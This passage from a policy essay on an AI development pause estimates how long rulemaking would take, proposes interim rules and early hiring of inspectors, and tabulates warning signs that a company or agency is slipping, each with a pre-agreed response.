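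The time needed to write detailed rules determines how long the pause must last. The commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that agencies routinely need 12 to 24 months to publish a draft, answer comments and issue a final version, so a pause that waited for the final rules would last almost two to three years. The United States could hardly pause for that long alone, because China would probably catch up first.

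The better solution is to take the detailed rules off the list of exit conditions. Congress could write the most important limits into the law and let the agency issue temporary rules that take effect immediately, then work on permanent ones after the pause. Inspection would then be the longest task at 50 weeks, leaving two weeks to spare. A month's delay in hiring inspectors would push that work past the end of the pause, so the government should start recruiting them before the pause begins.

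### Signs that the work is slipping

Most of these signs appear months before the pause ends. The terms should name a response to each sign, because people who are already late will find reasons to dismiss it.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Response to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of posts still unfilled after three months | The plan has a deadline but not enough staff | Borrow specialists from other agencies and raise pay |
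| An owner misses a monthly report | The task is late, or nobody is doing it | The coordinator publishes the gap within a week |
| An owner is "waiting for" another body | The task went to someone who cannot finish it | Reassign it or divide it |
| Evaluators get less access than the company promised | The company is protecting secrets or hiding problems | The company's training stays paused until they get it |
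| Exceptions for safety research keep growing | Capabilities work is continuing under another name | Outside assessors review every exception |
| Companies order many more chips | Progress will be very fast when the pause ends | Lower the limit on computing power after the pause |
| Testers cannot tell whether a model is safe | The company may treat an unclear result as a pass | Count it as a failure |
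| A company cites a rival's release as a reason to relax its rules, as 80,000 Hours notes OpenAI's framework allows | Competition is deciding when the pause ends | The company needs the regulator's permission |
| Someone rewrites an exit condition after seeing the results | The original condition was about to fail | The old condition applies until the next scheduled revision |
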